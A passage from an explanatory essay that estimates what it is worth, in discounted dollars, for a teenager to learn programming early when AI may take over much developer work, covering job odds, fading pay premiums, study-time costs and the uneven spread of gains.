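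That calculation is more reassuring about developers in general than about beginners, because firms can fill openings with career changers or experienced people from related jobs, or leave them empty and give the work to agents. The evidence therefore doesn't determine p for 2033. For a motivated teenager, 0.25 to 0.5 seems defensible, though p could be lower.

### How long the gain lasts

Past evidence suggests that this kind of gain fades slowly. Deming and Noray (2018), in *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, found that the pay advantage of applied technical degrees falls by more than half in the first ten years of work. A gain that halves in ten years keeps about 93 percent of its value each year. The gain in their 2020 paper declines more slowly, from 45 to 33 percent, and keeps roughly 99 percent of its value each year.

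The formula uses dollars, so these percentage advantages need converting. Computer science graduates' median pay rises from $87,000 early on to $120,000 in mid-career, according to VnExpress' *US's computer engineering grads post second-highest unemployment rate*, which cites the New York Fed. Earning 45 percent more than others at the start would be a gap of about $27,000, and earning 33 percent more later on would be a gap of about $30,000. By this rough measure the dollar advantage doesn't fade, because everyone's pay rises with age and the smaller percentage applies to a larger salary.

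The value 0.9 already allows for the gain to fade faster than it used to. If the gain didn't fade at all, the base-case payoff would be about $96,000. Counting only ten working years is also cautious. Counting forty would raise the base case to about $84,000, but would add almost nothing if s were 0.6.

The value of 0.6 is a guess, meant to represent the view that AI will do most deep learning work soon after today's teenagers are hired. Nobody has observed a technical skill losing 40 percent of its pay advantage every year across a whole profession. At 0.6, 81 percent of the payoff comes from the first three years of work, so a graduate who spent those years looking for a job would lose most of it.

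The formula may also overstate a short-lived gain, because it assumes that the first-year gain will still be $30,000 when the teenager graduates in 2033 and will only then begin to fade. That erosion has probably started if AI is the cause. If the gain shrank by 10 percent a year from now, the base case would fall from $65,000 to about $31,000. If it shrank by 40 percent a year from now, the payoff in the third scenario would be less than $500.

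The discount rate depends partly on personal preference. Four percent suits someone who is fairly patient and can borrow at low interest rates. At 8 percent, the base case falls to about $44,000. Starting work later also lowers the estimate, since a learner who takes a doctorate and starts in 2038 would get about $53,000 from the same gain.

### What the hours cost

The median American wage in 2025 was about $24.50 an hour. Studying five hours a week for 40 weeks a year takes 600 hours over three years, worth about $14,700 at that wage. The base-case benefit is four times that. The benefit in the fast-fading scenario is $16,000, only slightly more than the cost, so a teenager who expected that outcome should learn programming mainly for other reasons. At $12 an hour, which may be closer to what a fifteen-year-old could earn, the 600 hours cost $7,200. For someone who enjoys programming, they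 might cost nothing.

But this comparison overstates the benefit of an early start, because the $65,000 is the payoff from having the skill at all, not from learning it early. If early practice raises a future computing student's chance of a programming job from 50 to 55 percent, that increase is worth about $6,500, less than half the value of 600 hours at the median wage. To break even, an early start would have to raise the chance by about 11 percentage points, or by 6 points if an hour is worth $12.

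It is unknown whether early practice raises the chance by that much. A portfolio that wins an internship could easily do it, but a year of copying tutorials probably couldn't.

### An average that few people get

The $65,000 in the base case is an average, with half getting nothing and half getting $129,000. In the scenario where the gain doubles, 70 percent get nothing and 30 percent get about $259,000. The average is higher in that scenario, but a teenager is less likely to gain anything.

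Pay also varies widely among those who get jobs. The lowest-paid tenth of developers earned less than $82,460 in 2025, and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $214,670. For data scientists, the cut-offs were $67,240 and $199,130, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. Much of that range reflects age and location. The figures also leave out some bonuses, so they understate pay at the top.

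Suppose that of 100 teenagers, 50 never get a job that uses the skill, 40 gain $15,000 a year and 10 gain $90,000. The average gain among those hired is still $30,000, and the average payoff is still $65,000. But the ten best-paid people get about $388,000 each, or 60 percent of the total, while the other forty who are hired get $65,000 each. A few more very highly paid people at AI companies could raise the average a lot without changing the payoff for the other ninety.

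Assuming that the bottom half gain nothing is slightly too harsh, since some of them will use what they learned in other jobs. A teenager also doesn't have to commit all the hours in advance. Someone who stops after 100 hours because they dislike debugging has spent about $2,500 worth of time at the median wage. If half of the learners stop at that point and the others carry on to 600 hours, the average cost falls from $14,700 to about $8,600, and those who continue are the most likely to get a job.
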